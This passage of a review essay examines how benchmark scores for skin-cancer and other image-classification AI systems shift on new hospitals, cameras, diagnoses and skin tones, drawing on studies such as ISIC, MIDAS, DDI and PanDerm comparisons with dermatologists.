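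Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 public benchmarks for language models. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so it is smaller on a full benchmark, and four times as many tasks would halve it.

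For the full benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimated the excess in the winner's score by repeatedly drawing smaller random sets of tasks and comparing the winner's score on each set with the same model's score on all the tasks. After scaling for the smaller sets, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%, with an estimated excess of 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 records set on this benchmark in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. The researchers could not confidently separate the top 13 models.

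Luck of this size can reverse a close ranking, but it cannot explain a drop of ten points or more. A close ranking can also depend on the choice of metric. Møllersen and Holsbø cite an analysis of the 2016 skin-lesion challenge in which changing the metric completely reordered the top entrants.

### Pen marks and random seeds

Only an experiment can show whether a real system is vulnerable to a mechanism that works in theory. One likely cause of error is the violet ink with which doctors mark suspicious lesions, which appears in images from hospital archives. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions with and without such marks, and also cropped the images to remove the ink. They gave the images to a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The lesions were the same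 each time, so neither disease frequency nor case difficulty could explain a change in the network's performance.

| Image | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the network's melanoma scores for both melanomas and moles, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8% while the AUC fell by only 0.047. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink had appeared more often in the training images of melanomas than in those of moles. If so, the network had learned to treat ink as a sign of melanoma, which helps with archived images, where doctors had marked the lesions they found suspicious, but not in a clinic that marks every lesion before photographing it. Cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so something else around the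 lesion or in the framing of the picture probably also affected the score.

A developer who retrained that network on the same images would probably get the same fault again. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a less predictable problem, which they call underspecification. Training starts from random numbers, and many different networks can fit the same data equally well. These networks score about the same on the usual test, so the developer gets one of them more or less by chance. The researchers tested for underspecification by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random starting point.

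Fifty networks averaged 75.9% on the standard test of everyday photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, by more than the new camera's smaller sample could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, so a hospital that had checked one of them on its own new camera would have learned little about the other.

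The researchers repeated the experiment with ten networks that classify skin conditions, and compared accuracy across Fitzpatrick skin types. All ten came from the same training procedure, but some had larger gaps between skin types than others. This evidence is weaker, because chance could easily explain the variation for types II, III and V. The variation for type IV had a p-value of 0.03, but with four such tests there is about an 11% chance that at least one will reach 0.03 by chance, and the researchers call the result exploratory. It is still a reason for a developer to repeat the subgroup tests after retraining a product, even if the overall score hasn't changed.

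### When the ranking survives

The evidence so far suggests that a system's benchmark score can easily change between test set and clinic. But benchmarks have a much stronger record of predicting which of two products is better, which may be all a hospital choosing between them needs to know.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test for ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs on which much of modern image recognition developed. They took new pictures from the same website and period as the originals, hired workers through the same service and gave them nearly the same instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The order of the models barely changed:

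| Model | Original accuracy (rank) | New accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% (1) | 72.2% (3) |
| NASNet | 82.5% (4) | 72.2% (1) |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% (21) | 67.0% (21) |
| AlexNet | 56.5% (64) | 44.0% (64) |

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. This surprised many people. Researchers had been tuning models against the old test for years, and if the models had merely been learning its quirks, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a constant penalty that affected every model equally, but the results do not fit the idea that a decade of apparent progress was overfitting.

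Their better-supported explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. The workers had judged whether each picture showed the intended object, so the researchers could build alternative tests from pictures that more workers had accepted. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test with the most widely accepted pictures, and 11.8 points lower with pictures chosen to match the original test's acceptance rates. All the pictures were correctly labelled and came from the same pool, so a detail of data collection that most readers would skip changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

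Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the ranking survives. Give each algorithm a skill *s* and each image a difficulty, and let difficulty follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, then accuracy over the whole test is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

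With σ = 0.75, two algorithms with skills of 1.5 and 1 score 88% and 79% on a test with μ = 0. If μ rises to 0.5, their scores fall to 79% and 66%. The weaker algorithm loses more, but their order cannot change, because a higher *s* always gives a higher score.

The model depends on every algorithm finding the same images hard, but those images may not be hard for people. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, and in a small test, the shift to new images did not significantly affect average human accuracy. A benchmark could therefore rank algorithms correctly and still overstate their lead over clinicians.

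*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of new data. Old and new scores usually fell close to a straight line when plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. Old scores explained 99.6% of the variation in new ones on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. On animal photographs from cameras in new places, they explained 88.1% for models first trained on ImageNet but only 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

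The pattern did not hold on the data most like a hospital's. In the Camelyon17 task, a model must detect whether a patch of tissue contains breast cancer that has spread, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift between hospitals largely to differences in how they stain and photograph tissue. Their theory predicts a straight-line relationship between old and new scores when the new data keep the same pattern of variation, only stretched or shrunk, and a poorer fit when that pattern changes. An experiment with artificial noise supported this. Old scores explained 93% of the variation in new scores when the noise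 had the same structure as the images, and 44% when it did not.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports further exceptions, in which models that scored better on familiar data did worse on new data. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best score on familiar data will miss the one that does best on new data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can hide these reversals. The researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 within a subset of 55,000.

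The researchers had searched for the subset with the lowest correlation, so no hospital should expect exactly that mix of patients. But the reversal also held for models that were not used in the search, and it did not appear in random subsets of the images. The models that did better overall also did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or a widened central chest. A hospital that sees many such patients could be worse off with the higher-ranked model.

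*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests that the straight line appears so often because misleading clues still work in most popular tests on new data. If doctors had also pen-marked mostly melanomas in a second archive, testing on it would preserve the ranking and reward any network that relied on ink. The ranking may change only when the clue stops working, as it would in a clinic that marked every lesion.

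Rankings also carry over less well when the task changes. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took models with ImageNet accuracies of 57% to 83% and adapted them to six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images. On several of these tasks, the models with higher ImageNet scores were not consistently better. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that language models typically moved six or seven places in rank between tests of common sense and other language tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet rankings do carry over to other image benchmarks, even though absolute scores do not. It differs from Fang and colleagues partly over what counts as another task, since they chose data collected for practical use.

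*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) shows several of these problems in a comparison of six networks that classify brain tumours on MRI scans. Some test images duplicated training images, and accuracy was about four points lower on the test images that did not. The internal test did not distinguish between the six networks. On outside scans, also with duplicates removed, one network lost almost no accuracy, while MedSigLIP-448, which a developer would have chosen for its validation score, did worst.

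## Tests on images from new sources

Only 316 images in the 2018 ISIC challenge came from outside centres, and every lesion belonged to one of the seven categories that the algorithms had learned. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 round, which the organisers made more like clinical practice. The test now included images from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, which varied more in quality than the Vienna images used in 2018, and diagnoses that were absent from the training data. Sixty-four teams trained 129 algorithms on up to 25,331 images in eight categories, and the organisers tested the algorithms on 8,238 new images.

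### Harder images and unlisted diagnoses

The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. Barcelona had also supplied training images, so the drop was not due to the hospital being new to the algorithms. Most of the drop remained when unlisted diagnoses were excluded. The median algorithm scored 68% on the Vienna images, 49% on Barcelona images with listed diagnoses, and 42% when unlisted diagnoses were included. Mean AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.907, so reporting AUC alone would have made the change look small.

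The test also included images labelled external, apparently those from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. On these, the top 25 algorithms recognised 75% of melanomas and 92% of moles, compared with 70% and 74% on the Barcelona images. In this contest, at least, the algorithms did worse on messy images from a familiar hospital than on images from unfamiliar ones.

Some errors depended on where an image came from. In one group of Vienna images, the top 25 algorithms correctly identified 99% of the moles but none of the melanomas, although the group may have contained very few melanomas. Combalia and colleagues think this probably reflects the different shares of moles and melanomas in each source. If nearly every training image from one source is a mole, an algorithm can score well by recognising the source. Ink had raised the melanoma scores in Winkler's experiment, but here the algorithms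 recognised 53% of melanomas in images with pen marks, compared with 71% in images without them. Winkler photographed the same lesions with and without ink, whereas here the marked lesions may have been harder to classify.

Eighteen expert dermatologists classified images from the same test in batches of 30. They averaged 15.7 correct answers, and the best algorithm averaged 18.95. Both scored lower than in 2018, but the algorithms' scores fell further, and their lead shrank from 6.65 answers to 3.25. The comparison with 2018 is rough, because the experts, the algorithms and the number of categories all changed between the two rounds.

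Five images in each batch of 30 had an unlisted diagnosis, such as a scar, eczema or psoriasis. The correct answer for these was a ninth category, "not trained". The experts chose it 26% of the time, the algorithms 6%, and the three best algorithms 1%. Entrants knew about the ninth category in advance, and the winning team collected extra pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to prepare for it, but its algorithm recognised only 1.6% of the unlisted lesions in the full test.

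The scoring gave the teams little reason to do better on unlisted lesions. The nine categories counted equally, so an algorithm that never used the ninth lost at most 11 points, while one that used it freely risked errors in the other eight. The same mistake would be more serious in a clinic. The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the unlisted lesions as malignant, mostly as basal cell carcinoma, which is pink like many scars and inflamed patches. Combalia and colleagues warn that doctors who followed this advice might biopsy nearly half of these benign lesions. The experts also misclassified three-quarters of the unlisted lesions, but the number of needless biopsies they would have ordered depends on which diagnoses they gave instead.

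*Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that networks trained on the same 25,331 images also did badly on 26,591 new dermoscopic images from elsewhere, misclassifying 31.1% of the melanomas. The researchers then simulated using the networks for triage. The networks flagged 92.7% of all lesions for a doctor to see, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 8.2%.

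### Four algorithms on the same lesions

The 2019 challenge tested algorithms built for it. In a 2024 preprint, *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, Chiou, Omiye and colleagues ran four existing algorithms with published results, at their original thresholds, on a new collection of images. They enrolled 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic and photographed 1,290 lesions, usually with a dermatoscope and with a phone or tablet held 15 and 30 centimetres away. According to Stanford AIMI's *MRA-MIDAS*, most patients qualified because a dermatologist had judged that a lesion needed a biopsy or because a remote consultation had raised concern about one. The main analysis covered the 1,046 lesions that doctors biopsied.

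The algorithms had different histories and tasks:

- ADAE looks for melanoma in dermoscopic images. It won the 2020 ISIC challenge after training only on public images, as Marchetti and colleagues (2023) recount in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*.
- The HCI model sorts dermoscopic images into seven categories and learned from the Vienna collection.
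- ModelDerm is the Seoul algorithm that Han and colleagues tested on the Severance Hospital cases.
- DeepDerm follows the design of Esteva's 2017 network and accepts both dermoscopic images and ordinary photographs.

| Algorithm and task | Measure | Earlier result | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, melanoma or not | AUC | 0.857 | 0.82 |
| | Sensitivity | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| ModelDerm, malignant or benign | AUC | 0.86 | 0.68 |
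| | Sensitivity | 62.7% | 46.8% |
| | Specificity | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| HCI model, malignant or benign | Sensitivity | 58.7% | 58.2% |
| | Specificity | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| DeepDerm, three disease groups | Accuracy | 72.1% | 43.3% |

The earlier tests were not equally demanding. ADAE's results came from patients in a clinic and ModelDerm's from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, so their earlier scores already reflected part of the usual drop in performance. DeepDerm's 72.1% matches the figure that Esteva and colleagues reported for their original network, so the fall to 43.3% may partly reflect a difference between the two networks. Still, 43.3% is a poor score when guessing among three groups would give 33%. DeepDerm found only 28.0% of the malignant lesions and most often mistook the rest for inflammation.

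ADAE's developers had set its threshold to catch at least 95% of melanomas, and it did so again on MIDAS, flagging about 94 of the 97 melanoma images. It also flagged about 825 of the 949 other images, a specificity of 13.1%. Chiou and colleagues point out that the developers intended ADAE for lesions that a doctor already suspects of being melanoma, whereas MIDAS contains many other kinds. This difference explains only a little of the low specificity, which was still just 17.0% among moles, melanomas and related growths. The small fall in AUC suggests that with a higher threshold ADAE could have avoided many of the false alarms, though it would also have missed more melanomas.

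The HCI model seems at first to have kept its accuracy. The preprint puts it at 84.2% across the seven categories, close to the original 80.3%. But the model's sensitivity across those categories was only 43.3%, so it cannot have named the right diagnosis for 84% of the lesions. The higher figure probably comes from treating each category as a separate yes-or-no question. One wrong diagnosis then produces two wrong answers, for the category the model missed and the one it chose, and five right ones. If *e* is the share of lesions misdiagnosed, the average accuracy is

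1 − 2*e*/7.

An accuracy of 84.2% corresponds to *e* = 55%, so the model classified about 45% of the images correctly, which is consistent with its sensitivity. By the same measure, a program that labelled all 935 test images as moles would score 80%, even though only 276 of them showed moles.

ModelDerm's sensitivity and specificity both fell, so changing its threshold could not have restored its earlier performance. The Stanford dermatologists, who unlike ModelDerm had examined the patients, recorded their diagnoses before the biopsy results came back. Their first-choice diagnoses had a specificity of 80.0%, about the same as ModelDerm's, but a sensitivity of 78.4% for malignant lesions, compared with 46.8% for ModelDerm.

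The dermatologists' recorded diagnoses also understate how well they protected their patients. Melanoma was their first-choice diagnosis for only 57% of the melanomas in the analysis, but they biopsied all of them. They may have missed others, since verification bias affects this collection too.

For 27 of the lesions, mainly basal cell carcinomas and very early squamous cancers, all four algorithms misclassified every image they tested. The dermatologists diagnosed about half of the 27 correctly. This comparison favors the doctors because the lesions were chosen because the algorithms failed on them, but it suggests that a doctor could catch some errors that a second algorithm would repeat.

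### Other people's photographs

Chiou and colleagues photographed the same lesions from two distances, so they could separate the effect of distance from the effects of patient and disease. DeepDerm's sensitivity for malignant lesions was 30% at 15 centimetres and 17% at 30 centimetres. A clinic that took its photographs from the longer distance could therefore lose nearly half of DeepDerm's sensitivity. ModelDerm also did better with the closer photographs. On dermoscopic images, DeepDerm's sensitivity reached 37%, while ModelDerm, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs, did worse than usual.

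In a retrospective study, Rikhye and Lin (2024), working at Google and Stanford, instead attributed the loss of performance in a new setting to differences in the mix of skin conditions, rather than in demographics or image capture. The two findings are compatible because the mix of diseases may explain most of the average loss between two places with similar photography, while bad photographs can still greatly reduce performance where they are common.

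In *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*, ModelDerm's developers tested its 2021 version on pictures from hospitals in Seoul and Edinburgh and on 1,282 images posted to a melanoma forum on Reddit. The table shows the results at the threshold they had chosen to favour sensitivity.

| Source | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul National University | 0.969 | 90.1% | 91.7% |
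| Edinburgh | 0.925 | 97.7% | 52.0% |
| Reddit forum | 0.800 | 67.5% | 77.0% |

At the same threshold, the algorithm correctly classified more than nine in ten benign lesions from Seoul as benign, but only about half of those from Edinburgh. Changing the threshold narrows this gap. At the algorithm's other preset threshold, its sensitivity on the Edinburgh images was 90.6%, about the same as in the Seoul row. Its specificity rose from 52.0% to 77.3%, still 14 percentage points below the Seoul figure.

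Five specialists voted on the correct diagnoses for the Reddit images, which had no biopsy results, so some of the algorithm's apparent errors may be the specialists' own. The images also provide a real example of scores shifting with little change in the AUC. When the researchers divided the photographs by quality, the AUC was 0.810 for the adequate ones and 0.784 for the inadequate ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. At the fixed threshold, however, the algorithm flagged 63 of 85 suspected cancers in the adequate photographs and only 20 of 38 in the inadequate ones. Specificity was 73.1% for the adequate photographs and 82.7% for the inadequate ones. Poor photographs seem to have lowered the scores of both malignant and benign lesions.

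Photograph quality affected the six general physicians who judged the same images much less than it affected the algorithm. Their first-choice accuracy was 35.8% on the adequate photographs and 38.4% on the inadequate ones, while the algorithm's fell from 43.2% to 32.9%. The algorithm was therefore more accurate than the physicians only on the adequate photographs.

The same study includes 340 teledermatology images taken by patients, 35 of which showed diseases that the algorithm had not been trained to recognize. Adding those diseases to its list would not have been enough to match the dermatologists' accuracy of 60.1%. Even if the algorithm had named all 35 correctly, its accuracy would have risen only from 46.5% to 56.8%.

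Han and colleagues tested an earlier version of ModelDerm on the Severance Hospital cases and found an AUC of 0.863. With the MIDAS results included, AUCs for versions of this product range from 0.68 to 0.97. A buyer who saw only the highest AUC would have no reason to expect one as low as 0.68.

Han, Cho and colleagues, in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea* (2025), tried to estimate how well ModelDerm performs for its users. They measured a sensitivity of 78.2% on a large set of Korean hospital images. They estimated specificity from 1.69 million requests to the free web app. They had no biopsy results for these requests, so they assumed that every cancer warning was false. In Korea, the app listed a cancer among its three most likely diagnoses in 12.0% of requests, which gives a specificity of 88.0%. The true figure should be slightly higher, since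 some of the warnings must have been right. Specificity on benign tumours in the hospital images was 93.0%.

This is a sensible way to estimate specificity cautiously when cancer is rare, but it does not work for sensitivity, because nobody knows how many cancers the app missed. The hospital figure for sensitivity is probably too high for app users, given that sensitivity fell on the Reddit photographs.

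Scores do not always fall on new data. *Using deep learning systems for diagnosing common skin lesions in sexual health* reports that a system that distinguishes 33 skin conditions was about as accurate on a prospective dataset as it was during development. The researchers still want tests in other clinics and countries.

### Nine diagnoses or two

PanDerm's developers reported in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* that the model detected early melanoma better than clinicians did. In 2026, Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues tested PanDerm and an older neural network against 652 physicians. The 1,117 cases each included a dermoscopic image, at least one ordinary photograph and details about the patient. Physicians and algorithms chose among nine diagnostic categories. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin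 Cancer Diagnosis* gives the main results.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The ranking of the two kinds of AI system held up, with the newer model easily beating the older one. The claim to outperform doctors held up only in part, because PanDerm, given only the image, did better than physicians with less than three years' experience but only about as well as those with three to ten.

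The choice of cases probably helped the experts. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Thomas said the group thought earlier contests had been unfair to humans. The group used a test it had developed years before to assess students, with many kinds of lesion and some very rare tumours, such as Merkel cell tumours. Long experience is most useful on cases like these. The contests limited to melanomas and moles had similarly favoured the algorithms, and the mix of cases in a clinic probably falls between the two.

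PanDerm did worse when it had more information. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying this was probably because PanDerm had trained on close-up photographs, while the test included more distant and complex ones. This fits the effect of camera distance in MIDAS. It also weakens the argument that an algorithm will catch up with doctors once it has the same information, because the algorithm must also have trained on that kind of information.

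The order reversed on the simpler question of whether a lesion was benign or malignant, with PanDerm reaching a balanced accuracy of 0.82 from the image alone and the physicians 0.65. PanDerm correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions as benign, compared with 65% for the physicians, although the most experienced physicians found the largest share of the cancers.

One reason for the reversal is that the two questions count different mistakes. If PanDerm mistakes a harmless keratosis for a mole, it loses a mark on the nine-way question but not on the two-way question, so an expert who can tell them apart gains no advantage there. The other reason is that the physicians, according to McNulty, accepted more false alarms to avoid missing cancers, and each false alarm lowered their two-way score.

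Caution cannot be the whole explanation, though. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the published figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm and 65% for the physicians as a group. The average physician raised far more false alarms than PanDerm and still found no more cancers. PanDerm's AUC of 0.91, against 0.78 for the physicians' consensus, also suggests it was better at separating malignant from benign lesions.

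The physicians' two-way result, however, looks too low. Anyone who names the right diagnosis has also answered the two-way question correctly, so the physicians should have scored at least 65.9% on it, and probably much more. Their sensitivity and specificity of about 65% put them slightly below that minimum. The study may have collected or scored the two sets of answers under different rules, which makes PanDerm's large lead on the two-way question less certain than the experts' small lead on the nine-way one.

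The most relevant result depends on what the system is for. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the diagnosis, so nine-way accuracy is more relevant. For triage, the two-way question is closer to the decision, but balanced accuracy is a poor way to score it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. Missing one more cancer lowers sensitivity by one point, and avoiding nine false alarms raises specificity by one point. In balanced accuracy, a missed cancer therefore counts the same as nine false alarms. Doctors weigh the two differently, since they perform dozens of unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma they find, according to Marchetti and colleagues. At its implied sensitivity, PanDerm would miss about 30 of the 100 cancers, and a clinic could reasonably prefer a system that missed ten, even if its balanced accuracy were lower.

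## Performance across skin tones

A system can have a high average score and still hardly work for one group of patients. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than one in 200 skin cancer diagnoses in the UK, according to *Committee discussion*, which sets out the reasoning of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on the DERM algorithm. Suppose five of a service's 1,000 skin cancers are in these patients. An algorithm that finds 95% of the cancers in everyone else and none of these five still has an overall sensitivity of 94.5%.

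Most image collections can't be used to check for such a failure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*, a review, reports that only 2.1% of the images in existing datasets were labeled with skin type.

### Light and dark skin in the same test

Daneshjou and colleagues tested three algorithms on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of Stanford photographs that was the first public collection to combine biopsied lesions with a range of skin tones. To build it, they searched ten years of records for patients who had had a biopsy and described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. They took each patient's Fitzpatrick type from the notes of a clinic visit and checked it against photographs.

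The researchers tried to match each lesion on skin of type V or VI with one of the same diagnosis on skin of type I or II. The two patients had to be of the same sex and within ten years of each other in age, with diagnoses from the same three-year period, because phone cameras improve. If no exact match existed, the researchers accepted a similar diagnosis. The matched images included 207 of dark skin, 48 of them showing cancers, and 208 of light skin, 49 showing cancers. The other 241 images, of types III and IV, were not matched. Three dermatologists rated the photographs and found no significant difference in quality between those of light and dark skin.

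| | ModelDerm | DeepDerm | HAM10000 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in earlier tests | 0.93–0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AUC, all 656 images | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| AUC, types I–II | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| AUC, types V–VI | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity, types I–II | 41% | 69% | poor |
| Sensitivity, types V–VI | 12% | 23% | poor |

ModelDerm found about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin (95% confidence interval about 27% to 56%) and six of the 48 on dark skin (about 5% to 25%). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few cancers, because the intervals don't overlap.

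Daneshjou and colleagues' figures suggest that poor results on dark skin were only a small part of the reason for the overall fall in AUC, though their paper describes the fall as a consequence of those results. On light skin alone, ModelDerm's AUC was 0.64, no better than on the full set and about 0.3 below its earlier results. Also on light skin, DeepDerm lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing, and the HAM10000 algorithm lost nearly half. The published scores would therefore have been far too high even for a hospital with only light-skinned patients, and more misleading for one with many dark-skinned patients.

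The gap between the algorithms and clinicians also varied with skin tone. Three dermatologists who judged the same photographs had a sensitivity of 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin. DeepDerm's sensitivity was therefore 3 percentage points lower than theirs on light skin and 36 points lower on dark skin.

### What caused the gap

The AUC fell on dark skin for all three algorithms, which a badly placed threshold cannot explain because it affects sensitivity but not AUC. DeepDerm's AUC there was 0.50, equivalent to random guessing, which flags about the same share of benign lesions as of malignant ones. A lower threshold could have raised its sensitivity on dark skin from 23% to 69%, but it would probably also have flagged about 69% of the benign lesions.

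*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) recommends setting a separate threshold for each skin type. This greatly improved an algorithm's outlines of psoriasis patches on the darkest skin, without retraining. Separate thresholds can help when an algorithm tells diseased from healthy skin but its scores are too low for one group, but they could have done almost nothing for DeepDerm.

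Rare diseases explain part of the gap for one algorithm, ModelDerm. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diagnoses, ModelDerm's AUC was no longer lower on dark skin, but the other two algorithms still did worse on dark skin. ModelDerm's training images came from white and Asian patients, while the others' came mostly from white patients. This fits the idea that more varied training images help, although the algorithms also differed in the kinds of photographs and diagnoses in their training data.

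The researchers then retrained DeepDerm with methods designed to make an algorithm perform more evenly across groups, but the gap remained. The gap closed with fine-tuning, or further training, on the DDI images. The researchers could do this only for the two algorithms whose weights they had.

| AUC | Types I–II, before and after | Types V–VI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
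| HAM10000 algorithm | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, both algorithms were better than the dermatologists at identifying cancers on dark skin. But this was an internal test, because the new training images came from the same clinics and the same kinds of camera as the test images. Some of DeepDerm's improvement probably came from adapting to Stanford's photographs, since it also improved on light skin. That explanation works less well for the HAM10000 algorithm, which improved almost entirely on dark skin. This experiment can't show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital. The new AUCs were also still well below the original 0.88 and 0.92.

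Labels made by eye are another possible cause. If dermatologists miss more cancers on dark skin, an algorithm trained on their opinions will learn to call those cancers benign. The difference between the dermatologists' 72% and 59% could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 50 cancers, although Daneshjou and colleagues report a very small p-value. The evidence is stronger for common diseases, where the dermatologists' sensitivity was 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin (p = 0.0096). The researchers suggest that cameras reproduce the colours of dark skin poorly, that redness is hard to photograph on it, and that textbooks contain too few examples. However, wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because biopsies had confirmed every cancer in the HAM10000 training set, and the algorithm trained on it had the largest gap in AUC of the three.

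The gaps in DDI, of 0.09 to 0.15, are larger than the average across the field. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, reports an average AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Algorithms can also do poorly on lighter skin if it is uncommon in their training data. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an algorithm that was trained mainly on East Asian patients and did poorly on white Americans.

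### Doctors with and without AI advice

An algorithm that performs equally well on light and dark skin can widen the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned patients once doctors use it. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, along with trainees and other doctors, from 39 countries. The doctors diagnosed photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 diseases. Most were inflammatory diseases, such as eczema and Lyme disease, so the results apply only indirectly to skin cancer.

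Each doctor gave up to three diagnoses before seeing any advice. Dermatologists included the correct one 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19% of the time. Across all the doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. Among primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients, the gap was seven points.

On dark skin, the dermatologists also recommended a biopsy more often for eczema, which is not life-threatening, and less often for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can be life-threatening.

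The doctors then saw a suggestion from an algorithm and could add it to their list. They received one of two versions at random. One was a real network that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin types. For the other, the researchers imitated a future system by replacing 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

The advice raised the accuracy of both dermatologists and primary-care physicians by more than a third, but it widened the gap between primary-care physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. A test of the network alone would not have predicted this. One possible reason is that a doctor who does not recognise a disease on dark skin is also less likely to accept the right answer from a computer. Dr Moy, a dermatologist, pointed out to MDedge that the doctors worked from a single image. The gap might be different if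 they could examine the patient.

### Foundation models and chatbots

Some newer models appear to perform more evenly across skin tones. *DermINO* (2025) reports stable accuracy across all six Fitzpatrick types for its dermatology foundation model, and fairly strong results on types III and IV for PanDerm. These results come from a version of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of pictures from online atlases. Daneshjou and colleagues criticise that collection because its labels come from unknown or unreliable sources and no biopsies confirm its cancers. Similar accuracy across skin types on these pictures is therefore weaker evidence than similar accuracy on biopsied lesions would be.

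The skin type with the worst results also differs between models. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares three models by their score on their worst skin type, using 3,333 images from Fitzpatrick17k. SkinGPT-R1 scored 41.4% on its worst type, type I, the lightest. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, two general medical models, scored 28.1% and 9.8%, both on type VI. SkinGPT-R1 also led on DDI, although no model scored high there in absolute terms.

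Developers need to report scores like these alongside any measure of fairness. *DermoGPT* (2026) defines fairness on DDI as the accuracy in the worst group divided by the accuracy in the best:

Fairness = min(Acc) / max(Acc).

A model that is right 30% of the time in every group gets a perfect score of 1, while one that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin gets 0.84. The second model would serve patients of either skin tone far better, so *DermoGPT* also gives the accuracy for each group.

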